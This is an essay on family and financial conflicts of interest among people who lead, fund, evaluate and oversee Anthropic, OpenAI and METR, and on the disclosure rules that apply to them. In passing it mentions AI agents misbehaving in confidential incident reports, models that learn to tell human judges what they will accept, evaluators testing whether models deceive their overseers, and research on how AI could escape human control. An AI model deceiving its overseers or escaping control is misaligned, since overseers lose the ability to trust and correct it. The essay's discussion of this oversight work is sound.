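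The new share structure also weakens one reason he gave in 2024 for his wife not selling her equity: it carried important voting rights. The founders' control now comes mainly from the Class F share, which has no financial value. Unless the founders' agreement requires members to keep a minimum holding, she could sell or donate nearly all her ordinary shares without losing her part in the 50.1%.

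Her brother, Dario Amodei, has already given away shares on a small scale while keeping their votes. Lichtenberg reports that he gave 4.6 million shares, worth about $380 million at the offering price, to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements among the filing's exhibits that give Dario Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders. Daniela Amodei could do the same with the 80% she has promised. This would make the pledge binding and leave Karnofsky's household with a fifth of its present stake while he works on the company's safety rules. The couple might still want the charities to receive as much as possible, so some bias would remain.

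### What US securities rules make public

When Anthropic listed its shares, it became subject to the disclosure rules in Regulation S-K, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to companies that sell shares to the public. Private companies and funders such as Open Philanthropy do not have to follow these rules.

A company must disclose any family relationship among its directors and executive officers, including relationships by marriage and those as distant as first cousins. This covers the Amodeis, who are executives and directors. Karnofsky is not a director, so the rule requires Anthropic to mention him only if it counts him as an executive officer.

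The rule on related-person transactions does apply to Karnofsky. It covers transactions worth more than $120,000 between the company and a director, an executive officer, a large shareholder or a member of their immediate family, if that person has a material interest in the transaction. Immediate family includes spouses, siblings and in-laws, and companies normally treat a relative's job as a related-person transaction. Karnofsky is Daniela Amodei's husband and Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, and either relationship brings him under the rule. If his salary and stock together exceeded the threshold, Anthropic would ordinarily have to disclose his name, the family connection and the approximate amount. In a first registration statement, the rule covers about three financial years, which includes all of his employment.

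The company must also describe how it reviews such dealings. Nasdaq requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review them, even at a controlled company. Now that Anthropic is listed, independent directors should be reviewing the terms of Karnofsky's employment, rather than his wife or brother-in-law.

These rules give outsiders much more information than OpenAI's tax returns did, which did not include Karnofsky's ties to two senior employees. A listed company that employed a director's wife at a senior executive's salary would have to report it.

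The shares attributed to Karnofsky do not show what Anthropic pays him. Ownership tables of this kind leave out salary, and they count only options that the holder can exercise, and stock units that vest, within 60 days. The filing's cover page names both Amodeis and their posts but does not mention that they are siblings, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) uses the same wording. Family relationships and related-person transactions belong in later parts of a prospectus, so this omission does not mean that Anthropic failed to disclose anything.

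Even a company that complied fully would disclose only some of what matters for safety. The SEC wrote these rules to protect investors from executives who enrich their relatives at the company's expense. A company must report what it pays a relative, but not that the president's husband led the revision of its main safety policy, because that is not a transaction. If the revision raised the share price, investors would have no reason to complain, and the people exposed to any extra risk have no standing under these rules.

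### A tie inside the company compared with a tie to a funder

One could argue that Karnofsky's marriage stopped mattering once he joined Anthropic. People don't generally expect employees to judge their own company impartially, whereas grantees and readers rely on a funder to assess labs fairly. Karnofsky's colleagues also have strong financial reasons to favour Anthropic. If Kaplan had written the whole policy himself, he would still have had $20 billion at stake.

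This is mostly right about Karnofsky's own bias. His marriage added a great deal to the bias one would expect from the head of a foundation or a visiting scholar, but it adds much less to the bias one would expect from a lab employee.

The argument works less well for the company's internal checks, which depend on employees and directors who will tell the chief executive that he is wrong. Sharma describes a launch that a company has already promised to customers. The safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants to release, and the finance chief sees a shortfall in the quarter's revenue. Sharma asks whether anyone can insist on a delay if the chief executive objects. At Anthropic, the rules for such a dispute come partly from the chief executive's brother-in-law, and his sister chairs the board that would hear any appeal. Either could side with him without a corrupt motive, because they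 know him far better than they know the worried researcher and may have heard his side first.

Sharma recommends that boards specify in advance who can order a pause, what evidence should trigger one and who may override it, with the reasons recorded before the release. Such rules help at any company, but they are particularly useful when the people involved are related, because fewer decisions then depend on trust. Sharma also suggests planning for the cost of a 90-day delay. Executives, related or not, would be under less pressure to find reasons not to pause if the company had already set aside the money.

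Family ties can also make a company safer. The Amodeis left OpenAI together, partly because they thought it was neglecting safety for commercial products, and they have long known that Karnofsky worries about the same dangers. If the chief executive wanted to hold back a profitable model, he could count on the president and a senior member of the safety staff to support him against impatient investors. The founders' voting majority would protect all three from shareholders. The arrangement is a strength for anyone who trusts the family's judgement.

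But that strength depends on the family being right. If Dario Amodei wrongly believed that a model was safe enough, his sister and brother-in-law would be two of the people best placed to change his mind, and they might be blunter with him than any other employee would dare to be. But they would probably share many of his assumptions. Outsiders also cannot tell whether they have such conversations with him, and the company cannot require them to.

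The tie between the siblings therefore matters more at Anthropic than Karnofsky's marriage. He can draft rules and argue for them, but his wife and brother-in-law help decide whether the company adopts them and what happens when they become burdensome. METR and other outside reviewers can criticise those decisions but not reverse them. The trust can replace a majority of the directors, so its members' independence from the company, and from one another's employers and families, matters more than who Karnofsky reports to.

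## Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano: one couple across a funder, an evaluator, a government institute and Anthropic's trust

Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and ran the research centre where METR began. Ajeya Cotra, now his wife, worked at Open Philanthropy, which had funded that centre. He has since held a senior post at the US government's AI testing institute and joined the board that controls OpenAI, while she has become an evaluator at METR. Unlike Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, they have no publicly known fortune at stake, but between them they have worked for almost every kind of organisation that is supposed to check the labs.

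### What the record supports

The relationship became public through Scott Alexander's essay on Cotra's forecast of when AI would transform the world. Alexander wrote that "her fiancee Paul Christiano" had helped her with it. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), an audio version of his blog, released the essay on 24 February.

The essay gives no date for the start of the relationship. Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016, and Christiano was one of its technical advisers when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, so both worked with the same funder. The public record supports only a professional tie between them before February 2022.

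Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra for the forecast in 2020, and she put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052. Alexander expected her 169-page report to affect millions of dollars in funding. Christiano was well qualified to help with it, but he was still leading alignment research at OpenAI while she was writing it. If he helped her then, an employee of a lab was helping the funder judge how urgent the problem was.

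### Their posts side by side

| Period | Cotra | Christiano | Where their work met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy, senior research analyst | Runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Open Philanthropy funds ARC |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Runs ARC; becomes a trustee of Anthropic's trust | ARC's evaluation team becomes METR in December |
| 2024, to April | Leads Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme | ARC, Anthropic's trust and METR's board | ARC works in the field she funds |
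| April 2024 to 2025 | Leads the programme, then works on AI strategy | US AI Safety Institute and its successor | Both influence research on how to test AI models |
| 2026, to August | METR; co-leads an assessment of four labs | The institute's successor; returns to ARC in August | Both employers test the same companies' models |
| Since September 2026 | METR | ARC, the OpenAI Foundation's board and part-time government adviser | METR assesses OpenAI |

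For most of these periods, there appears to be no public record of either of them recusing themselves, though they may have done so. Open Philanthropy handled such ties internally, so outsiders could not have told whether Cotra stayed out of all discussions of ARC or recommended its grants herself.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to ARC

After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded ARC in April 2021 to work on the theory of alignment. One of its first problems was how to find out what information an AI model has when it may have learned to report whatever a human judge will accept. Christiano, Cotra and Mark Xu published ARC's main paper on the problem in December 2021, while Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy made grants to ARC worth about $1.5 million in 2022, the year Alexander mentioned the engagement.

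No public record shows that Cotra investigated or approved these grants. She was a research analyst, and other people could have handled them. But she had just written a paper with the applicant, so a colleague who wanted an opinion on ARC's research would naturally have thought to ask her. A recusal would have had to cover such conversations as well as the formal recommendation.

Christiano may also have had his own tie to the funder. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki describes him as both running ARC and serving as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the same time. The entry is undated and may list a role that had already ended. If it is accurate, Open Philanthropy was taking advice from the head of an organisation it funded, which would be a conflict of interest regardless of his marriage to Cotra. He could have influenced its view of which research was worth funding without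 ever discussing ARC's own grant.

A funder with no ties to ARC would probably have supported it too. Christiano was one of the main inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and few people in alignment had a stronger record. Any bias more likely affected the size of the grants or which other groups were not funded.

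Open Philanthropy distinguished between one-off conflicts, which arise from a particular transaction, and ongoing ones, which it called relational. An engagement to the head of a grantee is clearly ongoing. The conflict mattered more in 2024, when Cotra led the technical AI safety programme, because any request from ARC for more money would normally have gone to her team.

She could have passed such a request to a colleague, but her programme also judged groups that competed with ARC for money and researchers. Some of them presumably thought ARC's approach was a dead end. Christiano has written that the safety community undervalues this type of research. If Cotra agreed, she might sincerely have favoured similar projects, and nobody could tell whether she had picked up the view from her husband or reached it first through her own work on the same problem.

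Her time leading the programme overlapped only briefly with his time leading ARC, because he entered government in April 2024. By August 2025, ARC listed Jacob Hilton as its president and a board of three that did not include Christiano. His departure removed most of the conflict, but he was still ARC's founder and returned as its executive director in August 2026, so a funding decision made while he was away could have affected a job he later took. Cotra had left the funder before he returned.

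### METR's origin and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic made Christiano a trustee in 2023. In December of that year, ARC's evaluation team became METR, a separate nonprofit, and he served on its board and as a technical adviser. For some months he therefore helped oversee both Anthropic and an evaluator that had tested its models.

This was Christiano's own conflict of interest and had little to do with Cotra. As a trustee, he would have to judge how well Anthropic's directors were doing, and a critical report from METR might be awkward for directors he supported. He might also learn things in confidence from one organisation that were useful to the other. He was also partly judging how Anthropic applied responsible scaling policies, which he had helped to develop.

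A trustee, like an evaluator, is supposed to notice when something is going wrong. METR and Anthropic had both made Christiano's role public, so anyone who compared their websites could see the overlap. Neither appears to have published a recusal, though he may well have stayed out of METR's decisions about Anthropic.

Cotra's job could also have given Christiano a personal reason to avoid a fight with the people who run Anthropic. Karnofsky was a senior colleague of hers at Open Philanthropy for the whole time that Christiano was a trustee. If Christiano had wanted to remove one of the Amodeis from Anthropic's board, he would have been acting against the wife or brother-in-law of someone with influence over Cotra's career. There is no sign that the question ever came up. But a trustee can have this kind of conflict without holding shares or having relatives at the company, and a conflict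 policy that covers only a trustee's own relatives would miss it.

### Government service

In April 2024 Christiano became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The month before, the press had reported, citing at least two anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. A policy expert outside NIST defended his qualifications for some of the work.

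The reported objection was to a movement rather than to the marriage, but the marriage linked Christiano to that movement because Cotra was leading the technical AI safety programme at its main funder of such work.

Christiano left Anthropic's trust that year and gave up his roles at METR, apparently at about the same time. These departures are the clearest remedies for conflicts of interest in his career before 2026. Promising to stay out of particular votes would have been a poor substitute for resigning from the trust, because someone who tests Anthropic's models for the government should not also choose the company's directors.

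Cotra remained at Open Philanthropy until after 2025. The OpenAI Foundation describes Christiano's government work as evaluating frontier models, including abilities that matter for national security, and finding ways to reduce the risks. Open Philanthropy paid outside researchers to study many of the same questions. If the institute adopted a grantee's method, both the grantee and the funder would gain standing. Cotra might also have learned from Christiano which research the government would find useful, and funded it.

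Some of that would have been good for the public, because a funder that knows what a government tester lacks can pay somebody to produce it. But researchers with other ideas about testing had no comparable way to reach the institute. Outsiders cannot check how the couple dealt with this. NIST's ethics officials may have reviewed Cotra's job and given Christiano instructions, but such advice to individual officials is mostly confidential.

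The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Christiano lists himself as its former technical lead and a current adviser. METR belongs to the consortium of outside organisations that NIST set up around the institute, so it was already a partner of Christiano's institute when Cotra joined.

### Cotra and the assessment of four labs

According to 80,000 Hours, Cotra and her METR colleague Hjalmar Wijk led the Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR published in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR had access to the most capable models the companies were using internally, and to private information such as how the companies used those models. The companies also told METR in confidence about incidents in which AI agents had misbehaved.

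Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 and stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic in 2024, so his current government job was more relevant. The government and METR were both testing models from the same companies, and each had information that the companies would want kept confidential. Either spouse could have revealed some of it to the other in conversation, even unintentionally.

If METR and a government institute separately conclude that a model is safe enough, people will treat these as two independent opinions. They are less independent if an influential person at each has spent years discussing the subject with the other. The two may share a mistaken assumption, which neither organisation would then catch. Many friends in AI safety influence one another in the same way, so keeping spouses out of such pairs of jobs would only partly solve the problem.

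Under METR's disclosure rule, any statement about Cotra's role should be in the assessment itself. The assessment might not mention an effective recusal, because METR could reasonably consider the conflict mitigated.

Her move also added to METR's links with its old funder, Coefficient Giving. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points out that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving, which is also true of Cotra. Gyges also reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the think tank RAND, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but concedes that this cannot be proved.

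This evidence only weakly supports the suspicion. Funders often let another organisation choose the final recipients, and METR would be an obvious candidate for anyone paying for AI evaluation. Nothing public connects Cotra with the money. The evidence better supports the more modest point that METR can decline direct grants from a funder and still depend on it to some extent.

### OpenAI's safety committee and METR

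The couple's most serious conflict of interest began on 9 September 2026, when Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial company and a member of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. He kept his post at ARC and continued his government work one day a week.

He has promised to recuse himself, as a government adviser, from evaluations of Google's and Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. Including competitors makes sense because a government finding against one of them could benefit OpenAI. As a side effect, the recusal ends the overlap between his government work and METR's evaluations.

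The recusal does not cover Christiano's work at OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors to begin evaluations from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. METR is assessing a company whose safety practices Christiano helps to oversee. His committee may have to decide how OpenAI should respond to METR's findings, and could press the company to give METR more or less access.

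OpenAI's announcement described Christiano's years at the company, his government work and ARC, and called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. It did not mention Cotra or METR. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) did not mention them either, although it discussed AI risk and his reasons for joining at some length. METR's biography of Cotra lists her former posts at the funder but not her husband's position at OpenAI. METR's page on Karnofsky, who was only an unpaid adviser, does disclose his wife's job.

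METR has disclosed, in a statement quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. This is more candid than most organisations would be, but a reader could not learn from it that a leader of METR's four-lab assessment is married to a member of OpenAI's safety committee. The marriage is already public, so disclosing it would barely reduce the couple's privacy.

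It is hard to predict whether the marriage would bias Cotra for or against OpenAI. Christiano wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Given those views, he might welcome a severe report from METR because it would strengthen his case on the committee, so loyalty to him could make Cotra harsher on OpenAI. This may change the longer he serves, since a finding that OpenAI's safeguards had failed would increasingly reflect on his own oversight.

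Christiano could also have a financial interest in OpenAI, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether it pays him for his board work or whether he owns shares from his time as an employee. Former employees can keep their shares, as Daniela Amodei still had OpenAI equity more than two years after she left, but there is no public evidence that Christiano has any.

OpenAI's competitors have the most reason to worry about confidentiality. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic, and named METR as an example. METR would then have people inside Anthropic while one of its staff was married to a director of the foundation that controls OpenAI. If Anthropic responded by withholding sensitive details, METR's assessment would suffer even if Cotra had told her husband nothing confidential.

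### Who should step aside

If Christiano recused himself from everything involving METR, his committee would lose his help in understanding METR's findings. The committee needs outside evidence about OpenAI's safety, and he is on it partly because he can understand that evidence. He also wrote that the world should judge AI companies by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which makes the work of assessors such as METR especially important to his goals. With a narrower recusal, he could still read METR's findings and argue about them, but leave others to choose the assessors, renew their agreements and settle disputes over access.

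METR could separate the couple's work more easily. In November 2026 it listed 25 technical staff, so it could give the OpenAI assessment to people other than Cotra and ask her to stay out of the discussion. It is harder to decide what she should do about assessments of several companies at once. If an OpenAI director should not evaluate Google's models for the government, there is some reason for his wife not to compare Google with OpenAI for METR.

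Unlike Christiano, Cotra has no legal duty to OpenAI, and METR cannot order a company to do anything. But the OpenAI chapter of a comparative report is hard to separate from the rest, because a judgement that one lab's monitoring is weak often depends on how well the others do. Cotra could still work on how AI systems might escape human control, which is her speciality, and leave the verdicts on individual companies to colleagues. METR and OpenAI may already have made such an arrangement. They could publish it in a couple of sentences without revealing anything new about the marriage.

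## Shivon Zilis and Elon Musk: a family tie on OpenAI's board

Shivon Zilis kept her family tie to Elon Musk from OpenAI's other directors until a reporter was about to publish it, whereas anyone who looked could find out about Cotra and Christiano's marriage. Zilis joined the board in 2020 while working for Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She resigned in 2023, when he started a competing lab, xAI.

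Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the trial in spring 2026 made public sworn testimony and private messages about his tie to Zilis. They show in unusual detail what her colleagues knew and what they did about it. Nothing comparable is public about the other couples.

| Date | Event | What OpenAI's leaders knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Zilis advises OpenAI, then also goes to work for Musk | Both roles |
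| February 2018 | Musk leaves the board | His departure, but apparently not what he and Zilis agreed about her staying close to OpenAI |
| 2020 | Zilis joins the board | That she worked for Musk |
| 2021 | Zilis and Musk have twins | Brockman knew of the pregnancy, but she had not told him that Musk was the father |
| July 2022 | The press reveals the tie | That Musk was the father |
| February 2023 | Zilis decides to resign | Altman had found out about Musk's new lab |
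| March 2023 | Zilis leaves the board | |

### A go-between for both sides

Zilis was a venture capitalist who specialised in AI. In OpenAI's early days, Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now its president, offered her the job of chief operating officer. She chose instead to advise OpenAI unpaid for about ten hours a week, according to Local News Matters (2026). She met Musk through OpenAI and later worked for him at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink.

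In 2017 the founders argued for weeks about how to raise money for computing power, and Zilis carried messages between Musk and the others. She testified that they were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". She also often told Musk and one of his employees about her conversations with the other founders.

Altman and Brockman found her useful too. *She had four kids with Elon Musk* (Washington Post, 2026) describes emails on which they copied her at her addresses at Musk's companies, so Altman knew whom she worked for when he invited her onto the board in 2020. In 2023, he asked her whether he should tweet something nice about Musk. She also admired Musk openly. Fortune (2022) quoted her reply to a politician who had criticised him, in which she wrote that there was "no one I respect and admire more".

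Zilis's position was more ambiguous than that of the employees investors often put on company boards, whose loyalties the other directors know. According to OpenAI's (2025) motion for summary judgment in the lawsuit, Musk had no financial interest in OpenAI's commercial arm and in 2019 had asked Altman to make that explicit. Zilis had joined as a director of a nonprofit, with a duty to its mission, and her colleagues also valued her because she could reach Musk.

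### What the directors learned in July 2022

Around the end of 2020, Musk offered to be a sperm donor if Zilis wanted children, and she accepted. They agreed to keep his identity confidential. The Independent's *Mother of 4 of Elon Musk’s kids takes the stand* reports that she cited security concerns around Musk as the reason. In July 2022 Business Insider told her that it had court filings naming him as the father and would publish an article that day. She then called Altman.

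Some directors thought this was grounds for removing her. Brockman testified that he, Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for keeping her, and the board let her stay. She had told Brockman that her relationship with Musk was platonic. He said he trusted her to keep "the Elon conflict under control".

All three of Zilis's defenders were founders of OpenAI who had relied on her for years. They knew her better than the outside directors did, but they also had more to lose if she left, because Musk was attacking OpenAI and Altman on Twitter and she was one of the few people who could talk to him. The decision also left Zilis largely responsible for managing her own conflict of interest, just after she had admitted to keeping an important part of it from them. Nothing reported from the trial suggests that the board made her recuse herself or withheld documents from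 her, though it may have set limits privately.

The board seems to have given too much weight to whether the relationship was platonic. Zilis testified that she and Musk had briefly been romantically involved years earlier but were not a couple when she accepted his offer to be a sperm donor. If he had remained a secret donor, as they had planned, the tie might have added little to the loyalty she already owed him as an employee. But Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* that he became a father to the children, and he now calls Zilis his partner. That tie is harder to end than a job, because parents cannot easily break off contact with each other. The directors could have asked her to tell them if the relationship changed, and reviewed their decision when it did.

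### Was she obliged to tell the board sooner?

Alnoor Ebrahim, a corporate governance expert at Tufts University, told the Post that directors who are unsure whether they have a conflict should not decide the question alone. He thought her silence seemed to go against good practice, but said it was uncertain whether OpenAI had clear policies for its directors at the time.

If the annual disclosure policy described in OpenAI's 2018 tax return still applied, Zilis should have received at least one reminder between accepting Musk's offer and the press call. Musk had suggested merging OpenAI with Tesla in 2017 and later planned to recruit OpenAI's staff for Tesla, so she had at least a potential conflict of interest. She may have believed she had nothing to declare because xAI did not exist yet.

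The confidentiality agreement made disclosure difficult but did not remove Zilis's duty to OpenAI. She could have told the board, without giving details, that she had a further conflict of interest involving Musk and would stay out of decisions that affected him. Her job at his companies would have made this sound routine. She could also have refused Musk's condition of secrecy or given up her board seat.

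Karnofsky served on the same board until 2021, and Open Philanthropy had published his tie when he joined, so OpenAI's directors could take it into account from the start. But they had to decide about Zilis within days of a news story, when they would have seemed to be punishing her if they removed her, or indifferent if they kept her.

The board dealt more conventionally with a financial conflict. Altman and Brockman had invested in Helion Energy, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, when OpenAI considered a large agreement to buy its energy. They disclosed their interests and did not vote, according to Local News Matters. Zilis testified that the proposal still gave her a bad feeling, because it seemed to come from nowhere and bet heavily on an unproven technology. Her complaint was reasonable, because the recusals did not explain why OpenAI was considering a supplier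 in which its chief executive had invested.

### Two accounts of what she told Musk

OpenAI's main complaint about Zilis was that she supplied information to Musk, whereas critics of Open Philanthropy worried mainly that people would favour a relative's organisation. *Mother of Musk’s children testifies about OpenAI origins at US trial* (Miller, 2026) reports that she spent hours on the witness stand disputing OpenAI's accusation.

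OpenAI's strongest evidence was a text exchange from early 2018. Zilis asked Musk whether he wanted her to stay "close and friendly" to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", or to begin distancing herself. She wrote that trust was about to get tricky and asked how to do right by him. Musk told her to stay close and friendly, and added that he planned to hire some of OpenAI's people. News reports disagree about whether he had already left the board by then.

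The messages are damaging because she asked Musk, rather than OpenAI, for instructions, and went on advising OpenAI after he told her he meant to recruit from it. But she did not become a director until two years later. Until then she was an adviser who openly worked for Musk, and the other founders communicated with him through her. The exchange is good evidence that she was loyal to Musk in 2018, but it does little to show that she passed on confidential board business after 2020.

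Zilis testified that once she joined the board, she did not discuss her work there with Musk. Asked whether her loyalties were divided, she said that her allegiance was to "the best outcome for AI for humanity". This does not really answer the question, because someone with that allegiance might sincerely conclude that Musk would handle AI better than Altman, and so help Musk.

Zilis's vote for the 2023 Microsoft agreement is better evidence in her favor. Under that agreement, Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI and gained greater rights to some of its intellectual property. Musk had been calling OpenAI a pawn of Microsoft since at least the previous summer, and he later made the deal central to his lawsuit. If she had been on the board just to do what he wanted, she would presumably have voted against it. But the vote does not show whether she told him anything. A director can vote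 independently and still talk too freely at home, and a rival would have learned a great deal from the terms of that deal.

Gold reports that OpenAI also alleges Zilis knew, while she was a director, that Musk planned to start a competitor, before his plan became public. If she did, she should have told the board or resigned as soon as she knew. The public evidence does not show when she found out.

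Both sides had reasons to shape the story. One of OpenAI's defences was that Musk had waited too long to sue, and this defence was stronger the more he had known about its plans in 2018 and 2019. An informant inside OpenAI would have helped explain how he knew, but OpenAI hardly needed that explanation, because Altman himself had sent Musk a draft press release about the new for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. Zilis still worked for Musk, and admitting that she had leaked board business would have meant admitting that she had breached her duties as a director.

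At most, the evidence shows that Zilis regularly told Musk about OpenAI before 2020, often with the other founders' knowledge, and at least once privately asked him how she could be most useful. It does not show that she gave him confidential information as a director.

### Why she had to leave

In February 2023, Zilis texted a friend that she had to resign from OpenAI's board because Musk's "effort has become well known". Altman had discovered that Musk was planning an AI company and recruiting from OpenAI. Taken literally, her text means that she was leaving because other people had found out, which would fit OpenAI's allegation that she had known about his plans for longer. But people rarely choose their words carefully when texting a friend, and she went on to give the competition and the recruiting as her reasons. She wrote that there was "nothing to be done" when the father of her children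 was starting a competitor.

She was right about that. Almost everything OpenAI's board discussed could have helped another AI lab, including OpenAI's finances, its plans for new models and which of its researchers might be persuaded to leave. To protect itself, OpenAI would have had to exclude her from most meetings and withhold most documents, leaving her able to supervise very little. She could not have removed the conflict by selling shares, as an investor might, because it came from a family tie that would have remained even if she had resigned from Musk's companies.

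Loeber dates Zilis's resignation to 23 March 2023, at least three weeks after the text messages. It is not public whether she attended any meetings or saw any board papers in between. The Information broke the news in an exclusive, *Shivon Zilis, Musk Associate, Leaves OpenAI Board*, and Loeber could find no stated reason for her departure. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who left the same board that winter, had said he wanted to avoid potential conflicts with his investments. OpenAI could have given a similar one-sentence explanation for Zilis without discussing her family, since the tie had been public for eight months.

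Zilis lost her board seat because Musk's decision had made her conflict of interest unmanageable. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes her telling a friend that she was "bummed", because the seat had been a good way to keep contributing while she raised children. Musk apologised to her for the friendships she had lost as a result. People in her position have a strong personal reason to delay disclosing a conflict, because they may lose a post they value over something a relative has done.

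Zilis still had her knowledge of OpenAI when she left the board. Her friend suggested that Musk put her on the board of his new company. That does not seem to have happened, but according to Gold she went on to hold a senior role at xAI as well as at Tesla and Neuralink. Former directors generally still have to keep a company's secrets, but that duty is hard to enforce when the secrets may influence a former director's advice without her repeating them.

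### From director to plaintiff

In November 2024 Zilis joined Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024) lists her as a plaintiff beside Musk and xAI, the competitor whose creation had forced her off OpenAI's board. The plaintiffs' claims included self-dealing and breach of charitable trust.

Zilis's past as a director may have made her a useful ally. Under California law, only certain people can sue over the misuse of a charity's assets, including its directors and anyone to whom the state's attorney general grants "relator status", or permission to sue. Musk and Zilis applied for this status together. The attorney general turned them down in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). By late May, Zilis had withdrawn from the case at her own request, and the only plaintiffs were Musk and xAI.

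The lawsuit attacked the Microsoft deal she had voted for, which made her part in it awkward. She testified that her opinion of OpenAI changed after Musk criticised the deal, and after Microsoft's chief executive helped restore Altman to his job in November 2023. Many people with no tie to Musk shared the second reason, but the first suggests that he influenced her view of OpenAI, at least once she had left the board.

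In 2017 the founders had been glad to have Zilis speak to Musk for them, and her messages from that time also became evidence in his case against them. In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that the case should go to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge cited a September 2017 email in which Zilis told Musk that Brockman wanted to continue with the nonprofit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote in a private note that he could not say they were committed to it. Musk's lawyer presented the ruling as confirmation that OpenAI's leaders had given Musk false assurances.

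The jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims. DW reports that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because the case was decided on the time limit, neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Zilis had acted for Musk while she sat on OpenAI's board.

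## What evaluators, auditors, foundations and governments require when relatives are involved

OpenAI's directors had to decide at short notice whether Zilis could stay on their board. Auditors, foundations, government agencies and research funders try to settle such questions in advance by listing which relatives count and what must happen when one of them has an interest in the outcome. AI evaluators have begun to publish their own rules, several of which are clearer about financial interests than about family ties.

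### AI evaluators

METR's short summary of its conflict-of-interest policy does not define a conflict or mention partners, relatives or household shares, so any rules about those are in the full policy. METR's ban on donations from employees of the leading labs is more specific. It also covers gifts made at their direction, so an employee cannot avoid it by asking a charitable fund to send the money. It is less clear whether the ban covers a gift from an employee's husband.

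An appendix to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how much power Anthropic had over the text. Anthropic could redact sensitive material, although it removed nothing, and it could have vetoed publication. METR wants to end the general veto in future reviews. The review includes no statement about conflicts of interest among METR's own staff. Perhaps nobody on the team had one, or perhaps METR had moved someone to other work.

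Apollo Research, an evaluator best known for testing whether AI models deceive their overseers, accepts payment from the companies it evaluates, but not payment that depends on the result. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone Apollo considers to have a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation. This commitment is firmer than the one in METR's summary because it specifies recusal. But the norms do not mention partners or relatives, so it is unclear whether a wife's shares in a company would count as her husband's financial interest, and her job there might not count at all.

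Apollo also shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. It presents this as a security measure, but it would also reduce what an employee could let slip at home, a risk that most conflict-of-interest rules don't cover.

Apart Research, a nonprofit that helps newcomers start research projects in AI safety, has a policy specifically on romantic and sexual relationships. Managers must disclose a relationship with anyone in their reporting line within 48 hours (Apart Research, 2025). Other employees must disclose any relationship that creates an actual or perceived conflict, and the policy lists hiring, internships and grantmaking as areas that call for disclosure or recusal. Open Philanthropy required investigators to update their lists only once a year. The 48-hour deadline is strict, perhaps too strict for people who don't yet consider themselves to be in a relationship.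 Because the policy is limited to romantic and sexual relationships, a manager's brother or sister would need a different rule.

### The evaluators' shared standard

The nearest thing to an industry standard is AEF-1, published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations. Transluce's *Governance* states that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs the forum. Evaluators who follow AEF-1 must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, and can publish a completed checklist with their report.

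The forum's critics think the checklist is too narrow. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. While he is evaluating her company, she offers him a well-paid job there. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

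The general duty to disclose potential conflicts should still cover the man's situation. But it relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, which is hardest when they are sure they are being fair. A specific question about siblings would at least make the man either disclose the tie or give a false answer.

Bak-Coleman also gives a real example, in which an evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. METR correctly answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment, because the question covers only people who already work for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman's source is the assessment's own disclosure section, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required.

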